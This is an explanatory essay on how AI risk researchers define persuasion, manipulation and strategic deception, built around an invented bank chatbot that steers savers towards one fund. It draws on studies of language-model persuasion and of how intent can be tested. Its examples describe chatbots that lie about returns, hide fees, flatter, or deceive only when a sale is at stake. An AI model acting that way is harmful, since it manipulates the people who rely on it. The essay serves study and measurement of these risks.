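# Persuasion as influence on decision-making: defining it for AI risk research

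## What persuasion means in AI risk research

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) commonly use "persuasion" to mean influence that works through a person's own thinking or decision-making and that the person could, in principle, resist. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception by large language models, uses similar wording. Large language models, which run today's chatbots, are computer programs that have learned from hundreds of billions of words to predict how people use language, and so can write replies. Jones and Bergen name political campaigns, fraud and appeals for people's time and money as obvious areas where a persuasive model could do harm.

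"Influence" is the broadest term in the definition. It means changing someone's beliefs or behaviour by any means, including physical force. It also implies a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on experiments at the UK AI Security Institute, Gausen makes this comparison explicit and also includes feelings, saying that human influence occurs where an AI system convinces people to do, believe or feel something they otherwise would not have.

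The definition covers only influence that works "through a person's own thinking or decision-making." That thinking doesn't have to be good, so a frightening anecdote can count as well as a table of figures.

The phrase "could, in principle, resist" excludes force, because a customer with a gun to his head has no real choice. A customer who gives in to a skilful sales pitch could have said no, though he may be tired or badly informed and quite unlikely to refuse. The words "in principle" cover such cases, since the definition requires only that he could have refused.

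### Beliefs, attitudes, preferences, decisions and behaviour

Suppose savers talk to a bank's chatbot while choosing between two investments, fund A and fund B. Many initially lean towards A, but the chatbot's replies favour B. At least five things about a saver might change during the conversation.

She may change a belief, which is something she takes to be true, such as that B charges lower fees. She may change her attitude, which in psychology means her general evaluation of a thing, whether favourable or unfavourable, weak or strong. The philosopher McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, explains that an attitude rests on some mixture of beliefs about the thing, feelings towards it and past experience with it, so the chatbot could make her like fund B more without teaching her any facts. A preference is a comparison between options, such as wanting B more than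 A. A decision is a choice among options based on what she believes and wants, such as settling on B. Behaviour is what she then does, such as moving her money.

These often occur together, but they don't have to. She can come to like B much more and still prefer A, or decide on B and never fill in the form.

McKenna observes that philosophers usually take persuasion to aim at beliefs, and perhaps intentions, whereas psychologists talk about attitudes. Some AI research follows the psychologists. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes research on persuasive language models as the study of how much their texts change attitudes, where an attitude change is a change in the direction or strength of an evaluation.

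The savers are invented, but Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), a team mostly at Google DeepMind, ran a very similar experiment in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. Participants were asked to divide an imaginary sum (1,000 pounds in the British version) between a stable fund and a riskier one to make the most profit over five years. Some then talked to a language model instructed to promote one of the funds, while others read information cards. Everyone then divided the money again. The paper calls the first division an "initial belief" and the last an "allocation decision", and reports the difference between them as "belief change", which it explains as a change in belief or preference. One number on a scale is therefore used to represent three of the five items. The study tested behaviour separately, by letting participants either keep a small bonus or stake it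 on the strategy they had just chosen.

### Where the definition came from

Communication scholars had been defining persuasion for decades before chatbots raised concerns. A common reference is Daniel O'Keefe's textbook *Persuasion: Theory and Research*, whose 2016 edition lists five features shared by the cases nearly everybody would call persuasion. Worthington's *What is Persuasion?*, a chapter of an open textbook, explains these features with examples from student life.

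- **Success.** "I tried to persuade her, but I failed" is ordinary English. "I persuaded her, but I failed" is not.
- **Intention.** Someone who talked a friend into a course without meaning to has to add the word "accidentally", because listeners will otherwise assume a purpose.
- **Some freedom in the person persuaded.** A student who steals her roommate's textbook has not persuaded the roommate to lend it. If she threatens eviction and the roommate hands it over, the case is debatable.
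- **Communication.** Pushing a roommate down the stairs towards the mess in the kitchen is not persuasion; talking him into going down to clean it is.
- **A change of mental state.** To persuade Alex that a minor in communication would help his career is to change what he thinks. To persuade him to sign up for one is to change what he does, and it implies that his thinking changed beforehand.

O'Keefe combines these into something close to a definition, "a successful intentional effort at influencing another's mental state through communication", and adds the condition about freedom. McKenna uses the same formula and makes explicit that the change must be in the intended direction. If the chatbot argues for fund B and the saver ends up keener on A, it has changed her attitude but has not persuaded her. Miller and Levine's emphasis in *Persuasion* is slightly different. They treat persuasion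 as a special case of social influence, an intentional act of communication that excludes force and achieves "private acceptance", which presumably rules out a listener who only pretends to agree.

Researchers extended this work to AI mainly in 2024. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) found the existing definitions of AI persuasion unclear and returned to a 1980s taxonomy that treats coercion, exploitation and persuasion as forms of influence. They define persuasion as shaping a belief or action in a way that a person can "theoretically" resist. For the outputs of AI systems, they simplified a definition from a communication research paper, *Persuasion in the Age of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. In that paper, Dehnert and Mongeau (2022) describe a message "designed to convince people to shape, reinforce,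 or change their responses", whereas El-Sayed and colleagues describe outputs that reach users in a manner "likely to convince them". Replacing "designed" with "likely" changes the test from what somebody meant the message to do to what it will probably do, which is much easier to apply when the sender is a program.

Jones and Bergen adopted the taxonomy with slight changes. They wanted a term narrower than "influence" but broader than "rational persuasion", which is the only kind some writers call "persuasion". They wanted this partly because people and AI systems told to change someone's opinion tend to mix fair and unfair methods in the same conversation.

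Jones and Bergen's definition retains freedom from O'Keefe's list, as the possibility of resisting. It also implies success, because persuasion is a kind of influence, and to influence someone is to bring about a change. It does not mention intention or communication. O'Keefe treats a change of mental state as the result of persuasion, whereas for Jones and Bergen persuasion works through the person's thinking and may change either a belief or an action.

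A year later, *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI* (Kong, 2025), a plan for a doctoral dissertation, summarised both papers by describing persuasion as a kind of influence aiming at others' decision-making. This wording makes decision-making the thing persuasion influences rather than the means by which it works, and "aiming" brings intention back into the definition. Even so, "influence on decision-making" is probably how most people would remember it. A saver who comes to believe something false about fund B, and has not yet decided anything, fits Jones and Bergen's definition, but whether she fits Kong's summary depends on how one reads it.

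### From influence to strategic deception

Jones and Bergen define persuasion as one link in a chain of terms. The examples from the bank are additions.

| Term | Meaning in Jones and Bergen | At the bank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Influence | Bringing about a change in someone's beliefs or behaviour | The bank closes fund A and moves everyone's money to B |
| Persuasion | Influence that appeals to a person's thinking or decision-making and that the person can in principle resist | The chatbot talks a saver round to B |
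| Rational persuasion | Persuasion that openly appeals to reason, evidence and sound argument | The chatbot sets out the fees and past returns of both funds |
| Manipulation | Persuasion that covertly exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making | The chatbot works on a saver's fear of missing out, and she does not notice |
| Deception | Manipulation that induces false beliefs | The chatbot tells her that B has never had a losing year, when it has had two |
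| Strategic deception | Deception that depends on particular rewards, incentives or instructions | The chatbot gives B's true record in general conversation and the false one when a sale is at stake |

Rational persuasion and manipulation sit side by side under persuasion; otherwise each term is a narrower case of the one above it. (Coercion and exploitation are also influence, but they branch off before persuasion.)

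Language models sometimes produce false statements for no strategic reason, which researchers usually call hallucination. If the chatbot invents a good year for fund B in this way and the saver believes it, the error counts as deception in Jones and Bergen's sense, and therefore as manipulation, although it is hard to see which weakness it "covertly exploits". They concede that their usage is broader than the ordinary one and that "misleading output" might be a better label for such cases. They keep the broad term because an experimenter often cannot tell which kind of falsehood a model has produced, and because accidental falsehoods can do damage too. They reserve "strategic deception" for systems that can tell the truth but selectively do not.

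### Typical features and sharp boundaries

O'Keefe listed typical features of persuasion instead of defining it because every concept has a grey area, so any definition will seem too broad to some people and too narrow to others. Worthington uses condiments as an example. Ketchup is one, a burger bun is not, and people can disagree about hummus. A list of typical features describes what persuasion is usually like without settling borderline cases, such as the roommate threatened with eviction.

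A boundary sorts every case into "in" or "out". Drawing one is often more trouble than it is worth for teaching or for surveying a literature, but a risk researcher usually has to count something, and counting requires a rule for borderline cases. Kong, for example, plans to take comments from an internet forum where people try to change one another's views and keep those that contain an intention to persuade. Human annotators will then label roughly 1,000 as rational persuasion and another 1,000 as manipulation, so that others can test whether language models can distinguish the two. Annotators have to pick a label for each comment, so if two of them draw the boundary differently, their disagreement will appear in the dataset as a difference between the comments.

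The bank would have the same problem if it wanted to measure the share of conversations in which its chatbot persuaded a saver. It would have to decide whether to count a saver who switched to B after misreading a neutral answer, and one who had already picked B and only became more certain. Both cases partly fit the typical features of persuasion, but to calculate a percentage the bank has to either count each case or leave it out. A sharp definition will classify some of these cases in ways that some readers think are wrong, but those readers can at least see which cases they are and recalculate the share.

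Without a shared definition, two studies can both report "persuasion" but count different things. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, examined 7,657 language-model replies in simulated everyday conversations and found at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of them, or 99.96%. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts significant shifts of opinion, in a human or in another AI model, and reports a "successful persuasion rate" of 98.8% for two of its models. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, counted people who signed a real petition, and found that a conversation with a persuasive model raised signing by 19.7 percentage points over a control group. The highest of these three figures comes from the simulated conversations, which had no human listener to persuade.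 There is also no known way to convert one such measure into another. Across 15 versions of the conversation in their first study, Hackenburg and colleagues found practically no correlation (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match) between how much a version changed support for a petition and how much it changed signing. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, faced this problem when they pooled seven studies comparing models with human persuaders, because the studies' measures ranged from attitude change and compliance to how persuasive people thought a message was.

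Anyone who writes a definition to prevent this has to make several decisions. They must first separate persuasion from coercion, attractive offers and nudges (changes in how the options are laid out). They must then decide whether the speaker has to intend to persuade, whether the attempt has to succeed, and whether the change in the listener has to be in a belief, a preference or a decision. They also have to decide which routes of influence qualify and where rational persuasion ends and manipulation begins. The last two decisions are practical: what to measure and against which comparison, and whether one definition can cover risks as different as a bad investment and a swung election.

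## Separating persuasion from coercion, offers and nudges

A bank that wants savers to move from fund A to fund B could give them reasons to switch, pay them, threaten them, or send them a form with fund B already ticked. Anyone counting the savers it persuaded has to decide which of these methods are persuasion.

The taxonomy that El-Sayed and colleagues adopted distinguishes persuasion from coercion and exploitation. Coercion works through "irresistible incentives", such as an imminent threat of physical harm. Exploitation takes unjust advantage of a person's circumstances, but it doesn't have to leave them worse off. For example, a bank that charges double to savers who can't reach another bank may still benefit them. The three categories can overlap. El-Sayed and colleagues' own example of exploitation is an AI system that uses someone's poor command of a language to manipulate them.

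They cite Faden and Beauchamp's *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), among others, for this taxonomy, but Faden and Beauchamp classify influences differently. *Paternalistic persuasion*, an article about doctors and patients, explains that they place influences on a line from controlling to non-controlling, with coercion at one end, manipulation in the middle and persuasion at the other end. Their chapter on the subject has no heading for exploitation. For Faden and Beauchamp, persuasion brings someone to believe something through reason rather than emotion, so that she freely accepts the belief as her own.

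El-Sayed and colleagues therefore kept the older vocabulary but classified manipulation as a form of persuasion, where earlier work had treated the two as separate. If the chatbot frightens a saver into fund B, it has manipulated her under either definition, but it has also persuaded her only under the newer one.

Persuasion also needs a boundary at the non-controlling end of the line. *Paternalistic persuasion* describes a version of this line for public health messages that puts informing and recommending before persuading. A chatbot informs a saver if it lists the pros and cons of both funds, and recommends if it adds "so I would choose B". Jones and Bergen's definition doesn't separate these steps from persuasion, so either reply could count as persuasion if it changed the saver's mind.

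### How wide the word should be

El-Sayed and colleagues cite the communication scholar Gerald Miller for the widest use of the term, in which persuasion covers all influence, including force and threats. But in his chapter *On Being Persuaded*, Miller separates persuasion, which relies on symbols, from coercion by guns or economic sanctions. He also argues that much persuasive talk is indirectly coercive, because it depends on whether the listener finds the speaker's threats and promises credible. He has a point, since a threat like "Move to B or we close your account" is made in words, and the saver has to think about it before it can affect her.

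With a wide definition, researchers don't have to judge how bad a threat must be before it stops being persuasion. But "persuasion" then means almost the same as "influence", which leaves no word for cases where the person had a choice. Akbulut and colleagues come close to this wide definition when they describe persuasion as any form of influence directed at changing a person's belief or behaviour. Read literally, their description makes coercion a kind of persuasion, which they probably didn't mean.

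The narrow use of "persuasion" covers only rational persuasion. El-Sayed et al. and Jones and Bergen both attribute this use to the philosopher Daniel Susser and his co-authors. Jones and Bergen report that it is meant to reflect autonomy. Someone persuaded by an open argument understands how and why she changed her mind and can stand behind the new belief, while someone who finds out that she was manipulated feels "played". This use suits ethicists because calling something persuasion already implies that it was fair. It is less suitable for experimenters, who would have to judge the fairness of every message before they could count any effect as persuasion.

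Jones and Bergen choose the intermediate use of "persuasion", which includes manipulation but not coercion. They need a word for experiments that mix fair and unfair methods, and they doubt that the line between the two is always clear. For example, it is hard to say whether a chatbot is being fair if it mentions only true facts that all favour B. They also point out that research on AI persuasion already uses the word this way. This last argument is one of convenience, but it is a strong one for anybody who wants to compare new results with old ones. Susser himself co-authored El-Sayed and colleagues' paper, which adopts the intermediate use, so the choice between broader and narrower definitions seems to depend more on what the definition is for than on any deep disagreement.

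The intermediate use has a cost as well. A finding that a chatbot is highly persuasive leaves open whether it argued well or lied.

### What it means to be able to resist

The intermediate use relies on resistibility to keep coercion out, so a lot depends on what "can in principle be resisted" means.

Influence is "resistible" if the person could have refused it, even if almost nobody does. Suppose the chatbot shows savers that B holds exactly the same shares as A and charges half as much, and nearly all of them switch. A definition that required a reasonable share of people to resist would wrongly exclude this excellent argument from persuasion, and would treat every improvement to an argument as a step towards coercion.

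Whether a person can refuse depends on their circumstances. Faden and Beauchamp therefore use a "subjective criterion of resistibility", which judges resistibility for the person under pressure. A saver with accounts at three banks can easily resist a threat to close one of them. Another saver, whose wages and mortgage payments all go through the threatened account, may have no acceptable way to refuse. A standard based on the average customer would not require knowing each saver's finances, but it would misclassify one of these two savers.

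The consequences of refusing also matter, but not in a simple way. Kiener (2021), in *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?*, notes that "easy to resist" could mean that resisting takes no special mental effort or that it takes no special psychological skill. He then compares an offer with a threat. In one case, someone offers you a million pounds for your sofa when you badly need money for your mortgage. In the other, someone threatens to beat you unless you sell it. You might find the threat easier to resist, but accepting the offer would be voluntary, while giving in to the threat would be forced. Kiener concludes that resistibility is only an "imperfect proxy" for the absence of illegitimate control, by which he means pressure that deprives someone of a fair opportunity to decide freely.

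This is a problem for El-Sayed and colleagues' wording, since a million pounds for a sofa looks very much like an "irresistible incentive" and would therefore count as coercion. One fix is to limit coercion to force and to threats that leave no acceptable alternative. However large the offer, the owner can keep the sofa and be no worse off than before. If she is desperate and the buyer takes unjust advantage of that, the offer is exploitation.

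Another of Kiener's cases is less of a problem for Jones and Bergen's definition. Alan tells the public that everyone has a duty to volunteer for medical research, but he has never volunteered himself. Carl, who runs a clinical trial and holds a grudge, surprises him on live television by asking him to take part. Alan sees what Carl is doing and, as an experienced interviewee, could easily dodge the question, but he is tired and says yes. Kiener argues that the consent is invalid because Carl set a trap and broke his duties as an investigator. Even if Kiener is right, that doesn't show that Carl failed to persuade Alan. The definition allows persuasion by wrongful means, and Kiener accepts that the standard for consent may be lower outside medicine.

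The requirement that a person be able to resist makes more sense if it applies to what the chatbot urges her to do, rather than to the techniques it uses. A saver could have refused fund B even if she had no idea how the chatbot was influencing her. If she had to notice a technique to be able to resist it, covert manipulation would not count as persuasion, although Jones and Bergen explicitly include it.

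When influence happens in several steps, it also helps to ask which of them the person could have resisted. Kiener imagines a patient, Betty, who rejects a cancer diagnosis because she distrusts her black doctor. The medical team sends in a white nurse from her religious community, knowing that she will believe almost anything he tells her. He tells her only to take the evidence seriously and decide for herself, and the evidence leads her to agree to surgery. Betty could hardly have resisted the nurse's influence, but she was still free to refuse the operation. A long conversation with a chatbot may contain many such steps, and a researcher who tests only the last one could miss strong pressure earlier in the conversation.

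### Six ways to move a saver to fund B

**An argument.** The comparison of charges counts as persuasion on all three uses of the word. The only complication is whether the saver can follow it. El-Sayed and colleagues say that an argument made in technical language that its audience can't understand is not rational persuasion and is closer to manipulation in disguise.

Whether a threat to close a saver's account is coercion depends on what she would lose by refusing. *Justifications for Non-Consensual Medical Intervention* borrows the philosopher Joel Feinberg's distinction between compulsion, which makes an alternative impossible, and coercion, which leaves it possible but attaches consequences bad enough to make it unappealing. Closing fund A and moving everyone's money would be compulsion. Threatening to close a saver's account is coercion if she can't reasonably do without it. If she could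 open another one in ten minutes, she can resist the threat, and it appears to count as persuasion under Jones and Bergen's definition.

El-Sayed and colleagues don't clearly separate manipulative persuasion from coercion. They list threats, including threats to withhold a benefit or end a conversation, among the manipulative strategies an AI system might use to persuade. But they also describe verbal coercion as the use of "forceful and threatening verbal tactics", so the same threat could count as either. *Persuasion or coercion?*, an analysis of interviews about community mental health care, found that professionals held different views of what "informal coercion" is.

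The bank offers a cash bonus of 200 pounds to anyone who moves to B. The saver can refuse, and she decides by weighing the money against everything else, so the bonus seems to meet both of Jones and Bergen's conditions. For Faden and Beauchamp it may be manipulation, because their definition, quoted in *Autonomy and couples' joint decision-making in healthcare*, includes "non-coercively altering the actual choices available to the person". El-Sayed and colleagues also treat promised rewards as a manipulative strategy, but they call the strategy deceptive only if the reward never arrives.

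A practical reason to leave bonuses out of research on chatbots is that the money makes B a better deal whoever announces it, so a leaflet might have moved just as many savers. But if the chatbot talks a saver into valuing the bonus more than she otherwise would, that extra effect is persuasion.

Suppose the application form opens with B already ticked. This preselected default is a nudge, and it easily passes the resistibility test because the saver can change the tick in a second. Thaler and Sunstein, who popularised the term, say that nudges "must be easy and cheap to avoid". It is less clear that a default works through the saver's thinking. It does if she sees the tick and takes it for the bank's advice, but if she presses "confirm" without looking, it works because she didn't think. Kiener classes nudges as "non-persuasive influences".

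Fund B charges a fee to savers who leave within five years, and the chatbot doesn't mention it. The saver can turn B down, but she can't weigh a fee she doesn't know about. On the narrow use of "persuasion", the bank has not persuaded her. On the intermediate use, it has persuaded her by manipulation, and also by deception if she now believes leaving is free. If the bank steers customers with poor English towards B because they are unlikely to find the fee in the small print, it is exploiting them as well. Charging her the fee later is not persuasion on any definition, because by then nobody is trying to change her mind.

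**A flattering appeal.** A bank's chatbot says, "You obviously understand markets better than most people, so you'll see why B makes sense." Refusing is easy, and the options don't change. Whether this counts as persuasion depends on whether persuasion has to work through reasons. Faden and Beauchamp's account would exclude it. El-Sayed and colleagues include flattery as a way of building trust and rapport. *Blurred lines*, a study of home-based care, places sweet-talking and coaxing near the persuasion end of the scale, and observes that the staff who do it often have the patient's well-being in mind. The chatbot's flattery may be meant only to increase sales, but motive plays no part in Jones and Bergen's definition.

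### The disagreement over nudges

Two papers from Google DeepMind, both co-written by El-Sayed and Akbulut, classify nudges differently. In 2024, El-Sayed and colleagues listed defaults, a common nudge, among the mechanisms of AI persuasion, along with decoys, which are extra options that make another option look better. In 2026, Akbulut and colleagues wrote that manipulation is "related to but distinct from" nudging, which they describe as altering the choice architecture, or how the options are laid out.

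The two statements don't strictly contradict each other. The earlier paper calls only some arrangements of choices manipulative, such as those that use people's biases to distract them from the most relevant information. The later one doesn't deny that nudging is persuasion, and its very broad description of persuasion would include it. Still, an auditor using the 2024 list would record the bank's ticked form as a mechanism of persuasion, while one using the 2026 definitions would leave it out of any count of manipulation.

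Chatbots make the line harder to draw because they can arrange options through what they say, much as a form does through its design. For example, a chatbot might always mention B first, or answer "which funds do you have?" with B and two obviously bad alternatives. One workable rule would be to count a nudge as persuasion when it is part of what the chatbot says to the saver, and to treat a ticked box on a form as another kind of influence. This would restore communication, one of O'Keefe's typical features, to the definition.

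### How people on the receiving end draw the lines

Muir, Dewdney and colleagues (2025), in *Social Influence across conversational contexts*, asked 164 people in the UK to imagine someone trying to talk them into something they were reluctant to do, such as handing over money. The participants rated 40 techniques on a scale where 1 meant persuasion, 4 manipulation and 7 coercion. They also rated each technique for harm, for how little choice it would leave them, for how well it would work on them, and for how far it would hide the speaker's intentions. These are the average ratings for five techniques that a bank might use:

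| Technique | Persuasion (1) to coercion (7) | Harm | Lack of choice | Expected success | Hidden intentions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Presenting logical reasons | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Promising rewards | 3.5 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| Compliments, praise or flattery | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| Stating contractual terms | 5.0 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Threats | 6.6 | 6.2 | 4.3 | 2.7 | 1.7 |

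Muir and colleagues found two clusters in the ratings, one for persuasion and one that combined manipulation with coercion, although the theory predicts three. Flattery fell mostly in the persuasion cluster. Ten techniques, including promised rewards, did not clearly belong to either cluster.

These participants thought that a speaker's intentions would be harder to detect in the persuasion cluster (4.1 on average, against 2.5), and hardest when the speaker was simply being friendly and helpful. Philosophers usually say the opposite, that manipulation is hidden and persuasion is open.

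Muir and colleagues report no significant difference between the clusters in how much choice people thought they would have. Choice may still matter to how people see these techniques, since the averages differ in the direction the theory predicts (3.6 for lack of choice in the manipulation and coercion cluster, 3.1 in the persuasion cluster), and the three techniques that scored highest for lack of choice were contractual terms, forcefulness and threats. But threats scored only a little above the middle of the scale. Participants also expected logical reasons to work on them better than threats would, so if resistibility were measured by asking people how likely they were to give in, arguments would score as less resistible than threats.

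The clusters differed clearly in rated harm, at 4.9 against 2.2. Some of that gap comes from the method, because Muir and colleagues used the harm ratings to help form the clusters. The main scale also placed manipulation halfway between persuasion and coercion, so participants couldn't answer that manipulation is a kind of persuasion, as El-Sayed and colleagues would. Even if people do tell persuasion from coercion by how harmful it seems, risk researchers can't define persuasion as harmless, because then there would be no point in studying how much harm it does.

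## Deciding whether persuasion needs an intention and a success

Someone who tries to persuade another person intends to change that person's mind, and may fail. Anyone defining AI persuasion has to decide whether persuasion requires that the chatbot in some sense intend the saver to switch to fund B, and whether it requires that she actually switch.

### Intention between people

Intention is one of O'Keefe's typical features of persuasion, and some communication scholars make it a strict condition. Miller and Levine use an example to explain why. A passer-by sees someone asleep on a couch in a student lounge, realises that she is tired too and goes for a nap. If the sleeper has persuaded her, it is hard to see what wouldn't count as persuasion.

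Philosophers sometimes require more. McKenna quotes a definition of rational persuasion by Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas, in which the persuader must intend both that the other person change her attitude and that she do so because she recognises the reasons he gives. This standard is demanding even for a human salesman, and it is hard to imagine how anyone would check whether a chatbot meets it.

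Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, dropped the requirement of intention and defined AI persuasion as any process in which an AI system alters its users' beliefs. They accept that persuasion usually requires intent, but point out that an AI system may persuade users of things its designers never had in mind, and that it is then difficult to know whether the system itself intended anything. One of their examples is LaMDA, Google's conversational language model. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, was investigating whether LaMDA used discriminatory language when he became convinced that it was sentient. He went public after his supervisor dismissed the idea and put him on leave. Google had not intended LaMDA to convince him of this, so under a definition that requires intention, the case counts as persuasion only if LaMDA itself intended to convince him.

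A problem with Burtell and Woodside's definition is that it counts ordinary question-answering as persuasion. Suppose a saver asks what fund B charges, the chatbot correctly answers "0.4% a year", and she chooses B. Under this definition, the chatbot has persuaded her because it altered one of her beliefs.

### What could count as a machine's intention

Jones and Bergen describe two options for researchers. A definition without mental terms avoids any claim about what goes on inside a language model, but it loses a useful distinction between a model that produces falsehoods at random and one that produces them when they are advantageous. The other option is to define "intention" in terms of facts about training or behaviour that a researcher can check.

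They give three explanations for why a model might behave persuasively. It may have learned to imitate persuasive writing in its training data. Its developers may have rewarded it directly for persuading people. Or it may have learned that an instruction such as "persuade X to donate money to charity" is followed by persuasive text. A researcher who knows which explanation applies can describe the behaviour quite precisely without saying that the model "wants" anything.

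*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines the related term "deception" as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" by a system that is pursuing something other than the truth. This definition only partly removes the need for intention. The word "systematic" excludes one-off mistakes without mentioning intention, but pursuing something seems to imply a goal, which someone still has to identify.

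A system's goal might be found in its training process. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) say that a system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases its reward, or reduces its measured error, during training. A chatbot whose developers reward it for every sale has an incentive to change savers' minds, but it may never have learned to act on that incentive, perhaps because it saw too little data. Carroll and colleagues therefore define intent separately, saying that a system has intent if it can be understood as "engaging in a reasoning or planning process" about how its behaviour affects some objective. Their subject is manipulation, but the distinction applies equally to persuasion.

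Carroll and colleagues see problems both with requiring intent and with leaving it out. There is no agreed way to measure intent, or to say how much of it is enough. But a definition that doesn't require intent includes accidental influence. Many systems try random actions during training to see what earns a reward, and one of these actions might happen to influence someone in a way that earns it. Carroll and colleagues think it would be too loose to call this manipulation when the system doesn't do it consistently.

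They also report a definition by Hal Ashton, inspired by criminal law. Under this definition, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, could observe whether the result occurred, foresaw that its action would cause the result, and benefited from it. The observation condition creates a problem in the bank example. If savers fill in the form a week after the conversation, the chatbot never observes a sale and so can't intend one under this definition, however hard it pushes fund B.

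The remaining option is to look for the intention in a person. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that an AI system can have an intention to manipulate users based on its designer's intention, but concedes that this is more complicated when the system acts independently of its designer. It suggests asking whether the harm was foreseeable, as courts do in negligence cases. That would make the bank responsible for effects it didn't want but should have expected.

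### Intention as a reason for acting

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes the most exact definition, which it builds in three steps.

Under one definition, you intend an outcome if you would no longer bother to act once that outcome was guaranteed. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If he were sure to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If the car were sure to burn anyway, he would still light the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car. More formally, an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if guaranteeing that some other action also caused that outcome would make the other action just as good for the agent.

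The next step deals with actions done for several reasons. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and no single one of these would be enough to make her give. So if she were guaranteed just the tax deduction whether or not she gave, she would still give. Ward and colleagues look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed together, would make keeping the money just as good. All three benefits are in that set, so Alice intends them. She also starts receiving the charity's newsletter, but she doesn't intend this because it is outside the set.

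The last step limits the intention to cases where the action makes a difference. Ward and colleagues imagine an algorithm that earns a reward when people watch videos. If a user falls asleep with the app running, he "watches" whatever the algorithm shows him, so the algorithm doesn't intentionally cause him to watch.

In symbols, the central condition is roughly:

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with Y fixed in the circumstances W]

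Here π is what the system actually does, π′ is an alternative, and E[U] is the reward the system expects. Y is a set of outcomes, and W is a set of circumstances. In those circumstances, the right-hand side fixes the outcomes in Y at the values they would have had under π. The system intends the outcomes in Y if the condition holds for Y and W but would fail for any smaller Y or W.

Suppose the bank's chatbot earns one point per sale of fund B. Out of every 100 savers, 30 buy B after a sales pitch and 20 buy it after a neutral description, and those 20 would also have bought it after the pitch. The pitch earns more points, so the chatbot gives it. If sales to the ten savers who buy only after the pitch were guaranteed, the neutral description would also earn 30 points, so the condition holds. It would fail if even one of the ten were left out. The chatbot therefore intentionally causes those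 ten sales, but not the 20 that would have happened anyway. If it makes the ten sales by convincing savers that B is cheap, it also intends them to believe that, because the definition covers the necessary steps towards a goal.

Applying this definition directly requires knowing what the system expects to happen, which is difficult to find out. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version. The researcher changes the situation so that the outcome has already occurred and checks whether the system behaves differently. They tried this on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, which they told to make the user say "banana". When a user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. GPT-4 stopped hinting when the user's question already mentioned a banana, but carried on when the question mentioned an apple. By this test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" and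 didn't intend "apple".

At the bank, a tester could write, "I've already moved everything to B." If the chatbot stops praising B, that is some evidence that it was trying to sell B. But a neutral chatbot would also stop comparing the funds once the saver had chosen. The tester should therefore also write, "I've already moved everything to A." A neutral chatbot would probably not question that choice either, while one trying to sell B would keep praising B.

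Ward and colleagues give an example of the test going wrong. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him to make explosives. More plausibly, GPT-4 didn't recognise what the French text was about until the user named the explosive, or the mention made it put safety before helpfulness. The wording of the test can therefore change the reply. The behavioural version may also ascribe intentions to any system that adapts to changes in its surroundings. Even a thermostat that stops heating a warm room would seem to have an intention, although Ward and colleagues say that the definition is more appropriate the better a system can be modelled as a rational agent.

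### Four chatbots that move savers to fund B

The choice between these options matters most where nobody planned the influence. Imagine four versions of the bank's chatbot:

- The bank has told the first to promote fund B.
- The second has no such instruction, but its developers trained it with a reward for sales.
- The third invents a year of excellent returns for B, and a saver chooses B because of it.
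- The fourth learned from financial journalism to call steady funds "sluggish" and risky ones "dynamic". That wording favours B, though nobody chose it.

Assume that each of them changes some savers' beliefs about the funds. The table shows which ones persuade on each definition.

| Chatbot | A changed belief is enough (Burtell and Woodside) | Training rewarded changing minds (incentive, Carroll and colleagues) | The system acts in order to cause the sale (Ward and colleagues) | The bank intended it |
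| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Told to promote B | Yes | Unclear, since training may only have rewarded following instructions | Probably | Yes |
| Rewarded for sales | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it learned to pursue sales | The sales, but perhaps not the methods |
| Invents a fact | Yes | Usually no | No, unless the invention depends on the sale | No |
| Has an accidental lean | Yes | No | No | No |

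The chatbot rewarded for sales might learn to alarm savers about inflation because alarmed savers buy more. The bank wanted sales and may never have thought about inflation, so looking only at its intentions could miss this influence. Carroll and colleagues cite the philosopher Marcia Baron, who holds that people can manipulate others without intending to, if they intend to achieve some aim and are reckless about how they achieve it. A similar rule would cover this bank.

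*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) defines deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver doesn't believe to be true. Whether the invented year of returns fits this definition depends largely on when the chatbot invents it. If the chatbot gives the same false year to a student writing an essay, with no sale at stake, it probably isn't deceiving anyone in this sense, though a saver who relied on that year loses just as much money whether or not the chatbot meant to deceive.

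The accidental lean is the most important case for a risk assessor to include, because it affects every conversation. If two million savers use the chatbot and the lean moves one in 200 of them, 10,000 end up in B because of it. A deliberate campaign that moves one saver in ten but reaches only 50,000 people moves 5,000. An assessor who requires an intention would therefore leave out the larger of the two effects.

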